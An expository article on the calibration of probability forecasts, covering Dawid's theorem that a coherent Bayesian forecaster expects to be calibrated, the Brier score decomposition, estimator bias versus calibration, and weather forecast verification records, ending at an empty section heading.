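# Calibration of probability forecasts, and why a Bayesian forecaster can be biased yet calibrated

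## Probability forecasts, coherence and calibration

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives to events and the frequencies with which those events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30 percent of the days for which he announced a 30 percent chance, on about 70 percent of the days for which he announced 70 percent, and so on. Statisticians use calibration to check forecasts, and philosophers of probability care about it because it links a person's degrees of belief to a public record. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), A. P. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities are logically consistent, and who learns each outcome before making his next forecast, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. Actual forecasters often aren't, so a forecaster can be biased even though his own probabilities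 give long-run miscalibration no chance of happening.

### Priors and bets

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event before knowing its outcome. Dawid treats the number as the forecaster's degree of belief given everything they know at the time, which may include the output of a computer model. He doubts that it is usually an estimate of a "true" probability. One could try to define the true probability of rain as the frequency of rain among all days that looked identical at the time of the forecast, but forecasters might disagree about which days those are. The forecast can therefore be compared only with the outcome, wet or dry.

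A Bayesian forecaster starts from a prior, the probabilities he holds before he sees any data, and revises it by conditioning on what he observes. Suppose a newcomer to a town thinks its climate is equally likely to be dry, with rain on 20 percent of days, or wet, with rain on 60 percent. Within either climate, he treats the days as independent. His forecast of rain for the first day is the average, 0.4. If it rains that day, he compares the prior probability of a wet climate and rain, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, with that of a dry climate and rain, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives the wet climate a revised, or posterior, probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and his forecast for the second day is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the first day is dry, the same calculation lowers the forecast to one third.

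Dawid's own example uses a broader prior, in which every rate of rain between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r wet days out of n, the next forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The forecast starts at one half, falls to one third after 3 wet days in 10, and is about 0.304 after 30 in 100.

A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Dawid explains coherence through bets, following the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. A forecaster's probability for rain is the price, in fractions of a dollar, at which he thinks it fair to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. If he gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, he should be willing to buy both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If he gives 0.3 to each, an opponent can buy both tickets from him for 60 cents and collect a dollar. He avoids a sure loss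 only if the two prices add up to one dollar. Similar arguments show that his probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add. Bets that are called off unless some condition holds yield the multiplication law, from which Bayes' rule follows.

Coherence is a weak requirement. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, but at least one of his forecasts will almost certainly be wrong within a week.

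### The calibration curve

A calibration curve groups past forecasts of equal or nearly equal probability and plots the fraction of occasions on which the event occurred in each group against the forecast probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the event occurred less often than forecast, and a point above it means more often. Meteorologists call the plot a reliability diagram, "reliability" being an older word for calibration.

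The number of forecasts in each group matters as much as the group's position on the diagram. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) therefore adds a second line to its 2025 diagram of tropical storm formation forecasts, showing the share of forecasts made at each probability. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a study of American forecasts of the probability of precipitation, uses a band around the diagonal. It counts a forecast value f as calibrated if the observed frequency lies within 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N) of f, where N is the number of times forecasters used that value. This 99 percent interval runs from 18 to 42 wet days for a forecast of 0.3 made 100 times, but extends little more than a percentage point on each side for the same forecast made 10,000 times. The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, but neighboring towns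 and successive days tend to have similar weather, so a band that accounted for this would be wider.

This kind of agreement in the actual record is called empirical calibration. Dawid defines it for a conceptually infinite sequence of forecasts, which any real record can only approximate.

### Whose probabilities?

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) treats the more general definition E(Y | f = γ) = γ as the basic one. Here Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, f is the forecast, and the equation requires Y to average γ over the cases in which the forecast was γ. The meaning of the equation depends on which probability distribution is used to take the average. If the distribution describes how the world in fact behaves, the equation is a claim about the world that a long enough record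 can test. If it consists of the forecaster's own probabilities, the equation expresses expected calibration, which a coherent forecaster always satisfies. For example, in every situation where he would announce a 0.4 probability of rain, his own probability of rain is 0.4, so by his own probabilities the average of Y over those situations is also 0.4.

Suppose rain actually falls on 80 percent of days in the newcomer's town, a rate he never considered. Each wet day triples his odds on the wet climate and each dry day halves them. After eight wet days in the first ten, the odds are about 1,640 to 1 and his forecast has settled at 0.6, where it stays. His empirical calibration is bad, but his expected calibration is still perfect and he has been coherent throughout. He gives a probability of less than one in ten thousand to 80 or more wet days in the next hundred.

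### Two calibrated forecasters

Empirical calibration also takes less skill than it might seem. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A gives the average rate, 0.3, every day. Forecaster B says 0.1 on 50 days, of which 5 are wet, and 0.5 on the other 50, of which 25 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is plainly more useful because B's forecasts distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

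The Brier score measures the difference. It is the mean squared error of the forecasts, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. A scores 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the 30 wet days and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the 70 dry ones, for an average of 0.21. B's average is 0.17.

A little algebra explains where the gap comes from. If a forecaster announces f on a group of days and rain falls on a fraction o of them, his mean score for the group is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). The same formula shows why the score rewards honesty: a forecaster who believes that rain has probability o expects his best score when he announces f = o. Averaging over all the groups splits the Brier score into three parts:

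Brier score = calibration term + uncertainty − resolution

The calibration term is the average of (f − o)², the squared distance between the forecaster's points and the diagonal. Uncertainty is the overall rate of rain times the rate of no rain, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and depends only on the weather. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency of rain and the overall frequency. A third forecaster, C, sorts the days exactly as B does but overstates the chance of rain on all of them, announcing 0.2 and 0.7.

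| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration term | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on all 100 days | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.1 on 50 days, 0.5 on 50 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 on 50 days, 0.7 on 50 | 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.195 |

C is miscalibrated but still beats A. A's forecasts are 20 points too high on the days that B marks as drier and 20 points too low on the rest. A's calibration curve cannot show this bias because it is a single point on the diagonal.

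Sharpness is the spread of the forecasts, regardless of the outcomes. A has none, and a forecaster who only says 0 or 1 has as much as possible. For a calibrated forecaster the variance of the forecasts equals the resolution (0.04 for B), so his sharpness reflects real knowledge. C's variance is 0.0625, which is more than his knowledge justifies. The usual aim is therefore to maximize sharpness subject to calibration, and *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, adopts it too. Bickel and colleagues found a good example of sharpness without calibration. In the warm season, The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were sharper than its next-day forecasts, but their Brier scores were worse than a forecaster like A would have got by repeating the average rate of rain.

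### The weather record

Weather forecasting became the model case because it is close to the setting theorists assume. The event is simple and recurs daily, the forecaster learns each outcome before forecasting again, and the forecasts are public. The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of precipitation in its public forecasts since 1965. When Dawid wrote, the standard evidence was Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which concluded from American programs that forecasters can state such probabilities "in a reliable manner." Dawid took this to show that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated, and noted that other studies of probability judgment had found some people who were not.

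Larger records have qualified that verdict. Bickel and colleagues collected almost 13 million forecasts for 734 American stations between November 2008 and October 2010, from the Weather Service and two private providers. The Weather Service's forecasts had skill. In the cool season, its next-day forecasts cut the Brier score by 47 percent compared with repeating the average rate, while B cuts it by 19 percent. Yet among its next-day warm-season forecasts, only the values 0.1 and 0.9 passed the strict test of calibration, though 0.2 and 0.3 nearly did. With so many forecasts, the band around the diagonal is very thin, so even a small error can fail the test. Raising the middle values by about five points would have improved the forecasts. Its three-day forecasts in the warm season averaged 0.158, though, while rain fell 21.9 percent of the time. Part of that gap may come from the method,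 since the Weather Service seldom displayed a 10 percent chance and the study counted a missing number as zero. The Weather Channel avoided saying 0.5 because it believed its audience would take the number as a sign of ignorance, and when it said 0.7 for the next day, it rained 84 percent of the time.

Forecasters no longer work as they did in 1977. According to Manikin and Rudack (2026), in *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, the Weather Service now starts its forecasts from an automated blend of many computer models, and local offices edit the first few days. Human judgment also affects the blend itself, because experts set the weights for the probability of precipitation by hand.

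Automated forecasts can be very well calibrated. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, tested a neural network on US rain in 2025, using days of each month that he had kept out of its training. When the network gave a 90 percent chance of at least 0.25 mm of rain in a six-hour period half a day ahead, that much fell about 90 percent of the time. When a cruder method, which combined hourly forecasts as though each hour's rain were independent of the last, gave the same probability, that much fell only 77 percent of the time. The two methods ranked the cases almost identically, so they differed almost entirely in calibration. Hamill works at The Weather Company and was testing its own system. The network was less well calibrated for heavier rain. When it gave an 80 percent chance of more than 10 mm two days ahead, that much fell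 88 percent of the time.

Forecasts of rarer events tend to be less well calibrated. *Radar Maxima* reports that raw model forecasts of heavy rain at 399 stations in 2024 were much too high, and that processing reduced the excess without removing it. Solar flare forecasts show a similar pattern. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) reports that day-ahead probabilities for M-class flares, the second-strongest class, were generally well calibrated, but those for the rarer and stronger X-class flares were overconfident.

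In all of these cases, somebody compared the forecasts with the outcomes and could see where the forecasts went wrong. The newcomer in the rainy town can also plot his own calibration curve, and he finds that it rained on 80 percent of the days to which he gave a probability of 0.6. This suggests that he is biased and should raise his forecasts. But he had already updated his probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of those outcomes. It is therefore unclear what he could learn from the curve that he has not already taken into account and, if he could learn nothing from it, how he could ever discover that he is biased.

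## What "biased" can mean, and which biases calibration allows

The newcomer's calibration curve shows that his forecasts of rain are too low, so in ordinary speech he is biased. Statisticians use the word for several faults, and calibration rules out only some of them. Estimator bias is the average error of an estimate over repeated data when the true quantity stays fixed. A forecaster can have it and still have a perfect calibration record. Prior bias is systematic forecast error caused by a prior that is skewed away from reality. The newcomer has this bias, which makes his record poorly calibrated but does not affect his expected calibration. Subset bias occurs when forecasts are right on average but systematically too high or too low on an identifiable part of the cases. It may not show up at all on an ordinary calibration curve.

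### Estimates that are biased and calibrated

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate how many degrees warmer a town is than the region around it. His prior for this difference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. He takes one reading, x, which equals the true difference plus a random error that is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior and the reading are equally precise, so Bayes' rule weights them equally, and his posterior mean is x/2, halfway between the prior mean and the reading. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the estimate is closer to the prior mean than the reading is.

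If a town is 2 degrees warmer than its region and the reading is repeated many times, the readings average 2 and the estimates average 1, which is 1 degree too low. In general, the estimator bias is minus half the true difference between the town and its region. The raw reading has no such bias, because its average equals the true difference in every town.

The estimate does better than the raw reading when we group towns by estimate instead of by true value. Suppose we have many towns whose true values follow the prior, and we pick out those with an estimate of 1, which means a reading of 2. Some of these towns are more than 2 degrees warmer than their regions and happened to give a low reading. Many more are less than 2 degrees warmer and happened to give a high one, because the prior puts most towns near 0. The true values in this group average exactly 1, so the estimate is right on average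 and the raw reading is twice as large as it should be.

Two different equations are at work here:

Unbiasedness: E[estimate | truth] = truth

Calibration: E[truth | estimate] = estimate

The calibration equation applies the earlier definition of calibration to estimates of a quantity instead of probabilities of an event. Senn (2008), writing about why research findings tend to look larger than they are, called the average in the unbiasedness equation the "forward expectation" and the average in the calibration equation the "backward expectation." He warned that an estimate can have one property without the other.

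| Estimate | Its average when the truth is 2 | Average truth when the estimate is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading, x | 2 | 0.5 |
| Posterior mean, x/2 | 1 | 1 |

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) shows that the same reversal occurs for any prior variance and any measurement error. Van Zwet and Cator argue that this matters in practice because journals and readers pay most attention to large effects. They are selecting results by the data, and using an unbiased estimator does not prevent the bias this selection creates. In the temperature example, when the instrument reads 2.5, the true value averages half that, although the instrument is unbiased. Van Zwet and Cator conclude that results chosen because they look interesting need shrinkage to reduce their bias.

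Dawid's forecaster starts out thinking every rate of rain equally likely. After ten days, his forecast averages 0.25 in a town where it rains on 20 percent of days and 0.75 in a town where it rains on 80 percent, so both forecasts are biased toward one half. But if every rate of rain really is equally common among towns, the towns where he has seen 3 wet days in 10 have an average rate of one third. He forecasts one third for these towns, and it will rain the next day in one third of them.

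Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, ran a simulation of this kind. They generated a million coins from a prior that made half of them exactly fair and gave the rest a chance of heads anywhere between 0 and 1, then flipped each coin ten times. Of these coins, 148,022 came up heads exactly four times. The unbiased estimate of their chance of heads is the raw frequency, 0.4. The posterior mean is 0.474, closer to 0.5 because so many coins are fair, and the true chances did average 0.474. The posterior mean is still a biased estimator, since for a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.4, the posterior means that Campbell and Gustafson list would average about 0.45 over repeated sets of ten flips.

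### Why no estimate can satisfy both equations

One might hope for a better estimate that is both unbiased and calibrated. Only a perfect one can be. Write T for the truth and M for the estimate, and average over the prior as well as the data. The average squared error is

E[(M − T)²] = E[M²] − 2E[MT] + E[T²]

If an estimate M of a true value T is unbiased, averaging M over the data with T fixed gives T, so E[MT] = E[T²]. If M is calibrated, averaging T with M fixed gives M, so E[MT] = E[M²]. If M is both unbiased and calibrated, its average squared error, E[M²] − 2E[MT] + E[T²], is zero, so M equals T with probability one.

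The proof assumes that the averages of the squares are finite. Peter Bickel and Colin Mallows (1988), in *A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates*, studied what follows when both equations hold. It is enough to assume that the truth has a finite average or cannot be negative, which is a weaker assumption.

*Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (Noorbaloochi and Meeden, 2015) gives a more exact version for Bayesian estimates. The expected squared error equals the average, over the prior, of the truth multiplied by the amount by which the estimate falls short of it. In the temperature example the estimate falls short by half the truth on average, so the product is T²/2. Its average over a prior with variance 1 is 1/2, which is also the variance of the forecaster's posterior. A Bayesian who is still uncertain must therefore have some estimator bias, and it comes from the same calculation that makes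 him calibrated. More observations reduce both the error and the bias.

The shrunken estimates have variance 1/2, the true values 1 and the raw readings 2. The proof in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (Ritov, 2025) uses this ordering. If estimates contain any error, calibrated ones must vary less than the true values and unbiased ones must vary more, so no such estimate can be both.

A flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over the whole number line, appears to be an exception. Under it the posterior mean is the reading itself, which is also unbiased, yet the error still has variance 1. But the weights of a flat prior add up to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution, and the averages in the proof do not exist. Consonni and Veronese (1993), in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, point out that for a common family of models, which includes the normal, a flat prior is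 the only one that satisfies both equations. They read this as a mark of how little information it contains, since whatever the instrument reads becomes the estimate. A flat prior would be an odd belief for the forecaster, because taken literally it would make him practically certain that the town's temperature differs from its region's by more than a million degrees.

### A prior in the wrong place

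So far the true values have followed the forecaster's prior. Now suppose they center on 1 instead, with the same variance, perhaps because the towns he studies lie in warm valleys. Someone who knew this would estimate (x + 1)/2. The forecaster still estimates x/2, so whatever estimate he gives, the true value is on average 0.5 higher.

His probability forecasts are miscalibrated too. Suppose he announces the probability that each town is warmer than its region. When he says 50 percent, the town is warmer 76 percent of the time. When he says 30 percent, it is warmer 57 percent of the time, and when he says 90 percent, 98 percent of the time. His calibration curve lies above the diagonal everywhere except at its two ends. If the truths had centered on 0, the whole curve would have been on the diagonal, even though his estimate for each town would have had the same estimator bias.

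Like the newcomer, he is still calibrated by his own probabilities, because Bayes' rule guarantees that the calibration equation holds on average over the prior he used. The equation can fail by any amount when averaged over the towns that exist. Campbell and Gustafson note that their coin estimates were calibrated only because the simulation drew the coins from the same prior that the estimates assumed. Van Zwet and Cator attach a similar condition to their case for shrinkage.

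A prior can be wrong without leaning to one side. If the true values center on 0 but have variance 4 instead of the 1 he assumes, then the towns where the forecaster estimates 1 degree actually average 1.6, and those where he estimates −1 average −1.6. His errors cancel over all towns, but his estimates are too close to 0 in both directions.

A wrong model for the data can also cause miscalibration. Physicists have long published intervals that were supposed to contain the true value of a physical constant 95 percent of the time. Gelman (2008), in *Rejoinder*, a reply to critics of Bayesian statistics, notes that fewer than 95 percent of them did, because the models left out systematic errors in the measurements. Those intervals used no prior, but he expected that Bayesian intervals based on the same models would have done no better.

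More data usually reduce prior bias. If the forecaster in the warm valleys takes nine readings in each town instead of one, his forecasts are only 0.1 too low.

### Right on average, wrong on every day

Suppose the wind in a town blows from the west on half of the days and from the east on the other half. It rains on 60 percent of west-wind days and 20 percent of east-wind days. A forecaster who ignores the wind forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain every day. Like forecaster A, who repeated the average rate, he is perfectly calibrated, yet each of his forecasts is 20 percentage points away from the rate of rain for that day's wind.

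A gambler with a weather vane could exploit this. On west-wind days he buys one-dollar rain tickets from the forecaster at 40 cents, and on east-wind days he sells the forecaster the same tickets at the same price, earning 20 cents a ticket on average. The forecaster is still coherent, because the gambler can lose on any given day.

Subset bias has to be defined only over groups of cases that somebody could identify in advance. Otherwise any forecaster who gives less than a 100 percent chance of rain would have it, because that forecast is too low on the days when it rains. The same restriction helps explain why estimator bias doesn't harm calibration. The forecaster's estimates are also too low for towns that are truly 2 degrees warmer than their regions. But nobody can identify those towns without already knowing the truth, while anyone can tell the wind direction from a weather vane.

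Two people might both forecast a 40 percent chance of rain every day for different reasons. One has never recorded the wind, and his only fault is that he lacks information. The other checks the wind each morning but is certain that it makes no difference. He therefore expects rain on 40 percent of both west-wind and east-wind days, which would make him calibrated on each kind of day, but he is wrong about both. Feedback would soon correct him if he had left some room for doubt, so the theory of calibration includes tests on selected days as well as on the whole record.

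### Priors over thousands of unknowns

Ritov argues that in very large problems a statistician can become nearly certain that a division of the cases makes no difference, without meaning to express any opinion about it. Suppose he has to assign a prior to the rate of rain at 10,000 stations and knows nothing that distinguishes one from another. The natural choice is to treat the rates as independent, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. This prior implies that the average rate over the first 5,000 stations is almost the same as the average over the last 5,000. The standard deviation of the difference is less than 0.006, so a gap of 0.1 would be more than 17 standard deviations from zero. Letting all the stations share an unknown common average does not help, because the prior still implies that the two halves nearly agree.

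Small errors in such a prior can also add up. Suppose the forecaster in the temperature example wants the total for 10,000 towns, and the true values center on 0.1 instead of 0. His prior shifts each estimate by 0.05 degrees on average, which is small next to his uncertainty of about 0.7. Over 10,000 towns the random errors largely cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 71 in the total, but the average errors from the prior all have the same sign and add up to 500. The sum of the raw readings would typically be off by only 100. For Ritov, the bias of Bayesian estimates begins to matter here. He notes that the Bayesian estimate of a total has to equal the total of the individual estimates, so the statistician cannot shrink the individual estimates without changing their total.

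Careful thought cannot be expected to settle which prior is right either. Ritov compares two normal priors with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 0.002. Nobody's beliefs about a single quantity are precise enough to choose between them. But the average of 250,000 draws, one for each pixel in a small picture, has a standard deviation of 0.002, so at about that number the two priors start to predict noticeably different averages. With ten million draws, the difference exceeds six standard deviations. A prior can therefore be very close to the truth for each unknown and still almost certainly be wrong about their average.

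The forecaster can fix this simple form of the problem by also putting a prior on the center of the truths, as Bayesians routinely do. Then 10,000 readings will locate the center to within about 0.014 degrees. Ritov accepts such hierarchical priors as a solution in simple cases, but his harder examples involve patterns that a hierarchical prior does not account for.

One of them concerns missing data, and the windy town can illustrate a simplified version. The forecaster wants to know the overall rate of rain, which is 40 percent, but his instrument works on only 60 percent of west-wind days and 40 percent of east-wind days. He knows these two figures but sees no reason to connect them with rain. Of the days he records, 44 percent are wet, so he estimates 44 percent. If he instead weighted each recorded day by the inverse of its chance of being recorded, he would get 40 percent. This is the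 classical Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which requires no belief about how wind and rain are connected.

The forecaster would probably notice the connection with only two kinds of day. Ritov's version has a great many cases, each with its own recording probability and at most one yes-or-no outcome, and a statistician who thinks the recording probabilities are irrelevant has no reason to use them. His estimate varies slightly less than the weighted one, but if he is wrong, more data do not help. The statistician Shira Mitchell made a related distinction in a question that Gelman (2018) discussed on his blog. Bias from shrinkage decreases as the sample grows, but bias from a skewed selection of cases generally doesn't.

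Gelman's *Rejoinder* had already given the usual Bayesian answer to such problems, that information distinguishing groups can and should go into the model. Ritov agrees that a prior which lets the rate of rain depend on the recording probability would fix the estimate. But he objects that the statistician adopts this prior for protection, after working out which estimator performs well, and that it doesn't describe the statistician's beliefs. In some of Ritov's examples, the statistician would even need a different prior for each question about the same data, and no single set of beliefs could produce all of them.

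How much this matters depends on the problem. A forecaster who can't rule out a link between wind and rain can express that belief honestly with a prior that allows for the link. If there are only a few possible links, he can do this for all of them. With thousands of unknowns, he can't list every pattern he would refuse to rule out, and any convenient prior will rule out most of them. Ritov's examples are a good reason to distrust natural priors in problems that large, but they have little bearing on a forecaster who predicts one daily event and has a long record.

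### Whether unbiasedness is worth having

A separate complaint is that Bayesian estimates are biased when the truth is held fixed, but this doesn't bother most Bayesians. Gelman's favorite example is the heights of mothers and their adult daughters. Suppose both groups average 160 centimeters with the same spread, and the correlation between mother and daughter is 0.5. If a mother is 180 centimeters tall, the Bayesian estimate of her daughter's height is 170, which is the average for daughters of mothers that tall. But the estimate is biased. Daughters who are 170 centimeters tall have mothers who average 165, so the estimates for these daughters average only 162.5.

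The unbiased estimate doubles the mother's difference from the average instead of halving it. It predicts a height of 200 centimeters for the daughter of the 180-centimeter mother, and 120 for the daughter of a 140-centimeter mother. Gelman calls this "truly ridiculous" and adds that no statistician would use it. Czyz works through the example on his blog with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. The typical error (the root mean square) is then 8.7 centimeters for the Bayesian estimate and 17.3 for the unbiased one. Predicting 160 for every daughter would give a typical error of only 10.

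A reader of Gelman's 2018 post recalled another example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose random events arrive at an unknown average rate, and we want to estimate the square of that rate. The only unbiased estimate is n(n − 1), where n is the number of events counted. If we count one event, the estimate is zero, which is impossible because a rate of zero would produce no events.

Gelman explains such results by noting that an unbiased estimate must be right on average for every possible true value, including very unlikely ones. To be right on average about daughters 200 centimeters tall, it has to give absurd answers about ordinary families. He thinks bias does matter, but "only conditional on reasonable values of theta," where theta is the true quantity. For instance, he can care whether a method exaggerates effects of a plausible size without asking how it performs on effects that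 nobody expects. He was blunter in *The bias-variance tradeoff* (Gelman, 2011), where he wrote that, given the model, there is a best estimate, and that a "taste for unbiasedness" has nothing to do with it.

Whether a Bayesian forecaster is calibrated in practice depends on where the model comes from. In the height example, the prior is the measured distribution of heights in a population, so the calibration equation holds in fact as well as under the forecaster's model. Ritov accepts such a prior as part of the description of the world, which any statistician would use. The newcomer, however, gave equal chances to a dry and a wet climate because he knew no better, and nobody had counted towns to see whether half of them were dry. Gelman's argument is a good defense of the newcomer against the charge of estimator bias. But it doesn't assure him that, among towns that look like his after ten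 days, it rains as often as he says, although his own probabilities imply that it does.

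## Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

According to the newcomer's own probabilities, his forecasts are right on average over all the towns his town might be. The same probabilities also imply the stronger result that his record in this one town is certain to be calibrated in the long run. John Pratt gave the earliest version of this result in 1962, in an unpublished seminar paper at Harvard Business School.

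### Pratt's coin tosses

Pratt's result concerns medians. Every evening a forecaster states his median for the next day's maximum temperature, the value he thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. A day is "high" if its temperature is above the median he gave. When he states each median he already knows which earlier days were high, and he still gives the next day a probability of one half of being high. His probability that the first two days are both high is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, and his probability for any particular pattern of highs and lows over ten days is (1/2)¹⁰, just as for independent tosses of a fair coin.

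The temperatures themselves need not be independent. Suppose his median for tomorrow's maximum is always today's maximum. Successive temperatures may then be very similar, and a heat wave may last for weeks. But a high day is now one warmer than the day before, and he gives that a probability of one half whatever the earlier temperatures were, because his median already reflects what he has learned from them.

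Suppose that 80 of the first 100 days turn out to be high. At the start, he gave a probability of about one in 1.8 billion to there being at least 80 high days, the same as the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 80 times in 100 tosses. He can't explain the result by saying that he wrongly assumed the days were independent, because their independence followed from his coherence and from his learning each outcome in time for the next forecast.

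### Dawid's theorem

Dawid extended this from medians to any events and any forecast probabilities. In an interview with Vovk and Shafer (2023), *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, he recalled that he came to the subject through twice-yearly meetings of physicians and statisticians at the Royal College of Physicians in London. They met to discuss clinical decisions and had begun to discuss probabilistic predictions, and he started to wonder when such predictions had any relationship to what one wants to know.

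The theorem uses the following notation:

- B_i is everything the forecaster knows at the end of day i. He forgets nothing, so B_i includes B_(i−1).
- Π is his probability distribution over everything he could ever learn. It may be any distribution at all, but he has only one.
- Y_i is 1 if the event for day i happens and 0 if it does not. He knows Y_i by the end of day i.
- f_i is his forecast for that event, made the day before. It equals the probability of the event under Π, given B_(i−1).
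- s_i is 1 if a selection rule picks day i for the test and 0 if it does not. The rule may use anything in B_(i−1) and nothing else.

Let N_k be the number of days that the rule has picked up to day k, p_k the proportion of those days on which the event happened, and q_k the average forecast for them. The theorem is then:

For every selection rule, with probability one under Π, if N_k grows without limit, then p_k − q_k tends to 0.

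For example, the forecaster who starts out thinking every rate of rain equally likely gives a probability of rain of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n. Suppose we test him only on days that follow a wet day, and the first five days are wet, dry, wet, wet and dry.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | In the test? | Error | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | wet | no | | | 0 |
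| 2 | 0.67 | dry | yes | −0.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | wet | no | | | −0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | wet | yes | 0.40 | 1/2 | −0.47 |
| 5 | 0.67 | dry | yes | −0.67 | 1/3 | −0.69 |

It rained on one of the three test days, and his forecasts for those days averaged 0.644, so the gap p − q is 1/3 − 0.644 = −0.311. By the theorem, he is certain that this gap will shrink to zero if the test continues forever. The proof uses the weights and the running total.

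### The proof

The proof is short, and Dawid adapted it from a standard textbook. He told Vovk and Shafer that he had learned the martingale theory he needed for it, "which wasn't very much."

The forecast error on day i is Y_i − f_i. On a day with forecast f, the forecaster thinks the error will be 1 − f with probability f and −f with probability 1 − f, so its expected value is f(1 − f) − (1 − f)f = 0. This holds whatever has happened before, because f is his probability given everything he knows.

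Next, we multiply the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 1/2, on the third by 1/3, and so on, and keep a running total U. U equals the total winnings of a gambler who buys one rain ticket from the forecaster on the first selected day, half a ticket on the second, a third of a ticket on the third, and so on, at the forecaster's price. The gambler knows how many tickets to buy before seeing the weather, so each purchase has an expected profit of zero under the forecaster's probabilities. The expected next value of U given the past therefore always equals its current value. A running total with this property is called a martingale.

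The variance of U stays bounded. A single error has variance f(1 − f), which is never more than 1/4. Errors on different days are uncorrelated under Π, since the later one averages zero whatever the earlier one was, and so their variances simply add. With the weights, the sum is at most

1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41,

where π is the ordinary circle constant. Without the weights, the bound would rise by 1/4 with every selected day.

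A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. Suppose that U kept moving back and forth between below 0 and above 0.1. Another gambler could buy a stake in U whenever it was below 0 and sell it whenever it rose above 0.1, making at least 0.1 on each round. But U is a fair game, so his expected profit is zero, and his expected gains on completed rounds must equal his expected loss on any unfinished round. The bounded variance limits that loss to about 0.32, so the expected number of completed rounds is less than four, however long the game lasts. The same argument works for any two levels, so U cannot swing forever. The bound on its variance also keeps it from going to infinity, so it must converge to a finite value.

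The last step is Kronecker's lemma, which turns a statement about the weighted total into one about the average error. Write U_n for the total after n selected days, with U_0 = 0. A little rearranging shows that

average error after n selected days = U_n − average of U_0, U_1, …, U_(n−1).

In the table, U_3 is −0.689 and the average of 0, −0.667 and −0.467 is −0.378. The difference is −0.311, the gap found above. If U converges, the average of its past values converges to the same limit, so the difference between them goes to zero. Since the average error is exactly p − q, this proves the theorem.

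The result is a version of the strong law of large numbers for quantities that may depend on one another. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) uses the same law in another setting to show that certain forecasting procedures are nearly calibrated with probability one, not just on average.

This argument requires only that each forecast be the probability, under Π, of the next event given the past. Almost any fixed recipe for forecasting meets that condition, even without a sensible prior or a realistic model of the weather. Suppose that someone announces 0.9 after every wet day and 0.1 after every dry one, for no reason. Multiplying his probabilities for each day's weather gives a probability for every possible sequence of weather, and under those probabilities he is certain to be calibrated. *Bayes with No Shame (2026)*, a paper that compares standards for judging predictions, lists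 this property separately from deriving every forecast from a single prior over a model's parameters. It calls the property a self-audit, in which a forecaster judged by his own predictive law "finds nothing to correct."

### How fast the gap closes

Dawid also derived a rate of convergence. If we weight the errors by 1/n^0.6 instead of 1/n, the squares of the weights still have a finite sum. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and it shows that the average error eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^0.4. The same argument works if we replace 0.4 with any exponent below one half. It fails at one half because the squared weights would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity. The rate could not be much better, since the frequency of heads in n tosses of a fair coin typically misses one half by about 0.5/√n.

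The theorem guarantees this rate only eventually, with no bound on how long it takes. For a record of fixed length, the variance calculation is more useful. If a forecaster tests himself on the first 100 days for which he says 0.3, the gap has a standard deviation under his own probabilities of √(0.21/100), or 4.6 percentage points. Over the first 10,000 such days, it is 0.46 points. Bickel and colleagues based the band they drew around the diagonal on these figures. A coherent forecaster who predicts one event a day, with feedback, gets the same figures without assuming that the days are independent.

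### Thirty percent days and 75 percent intervals

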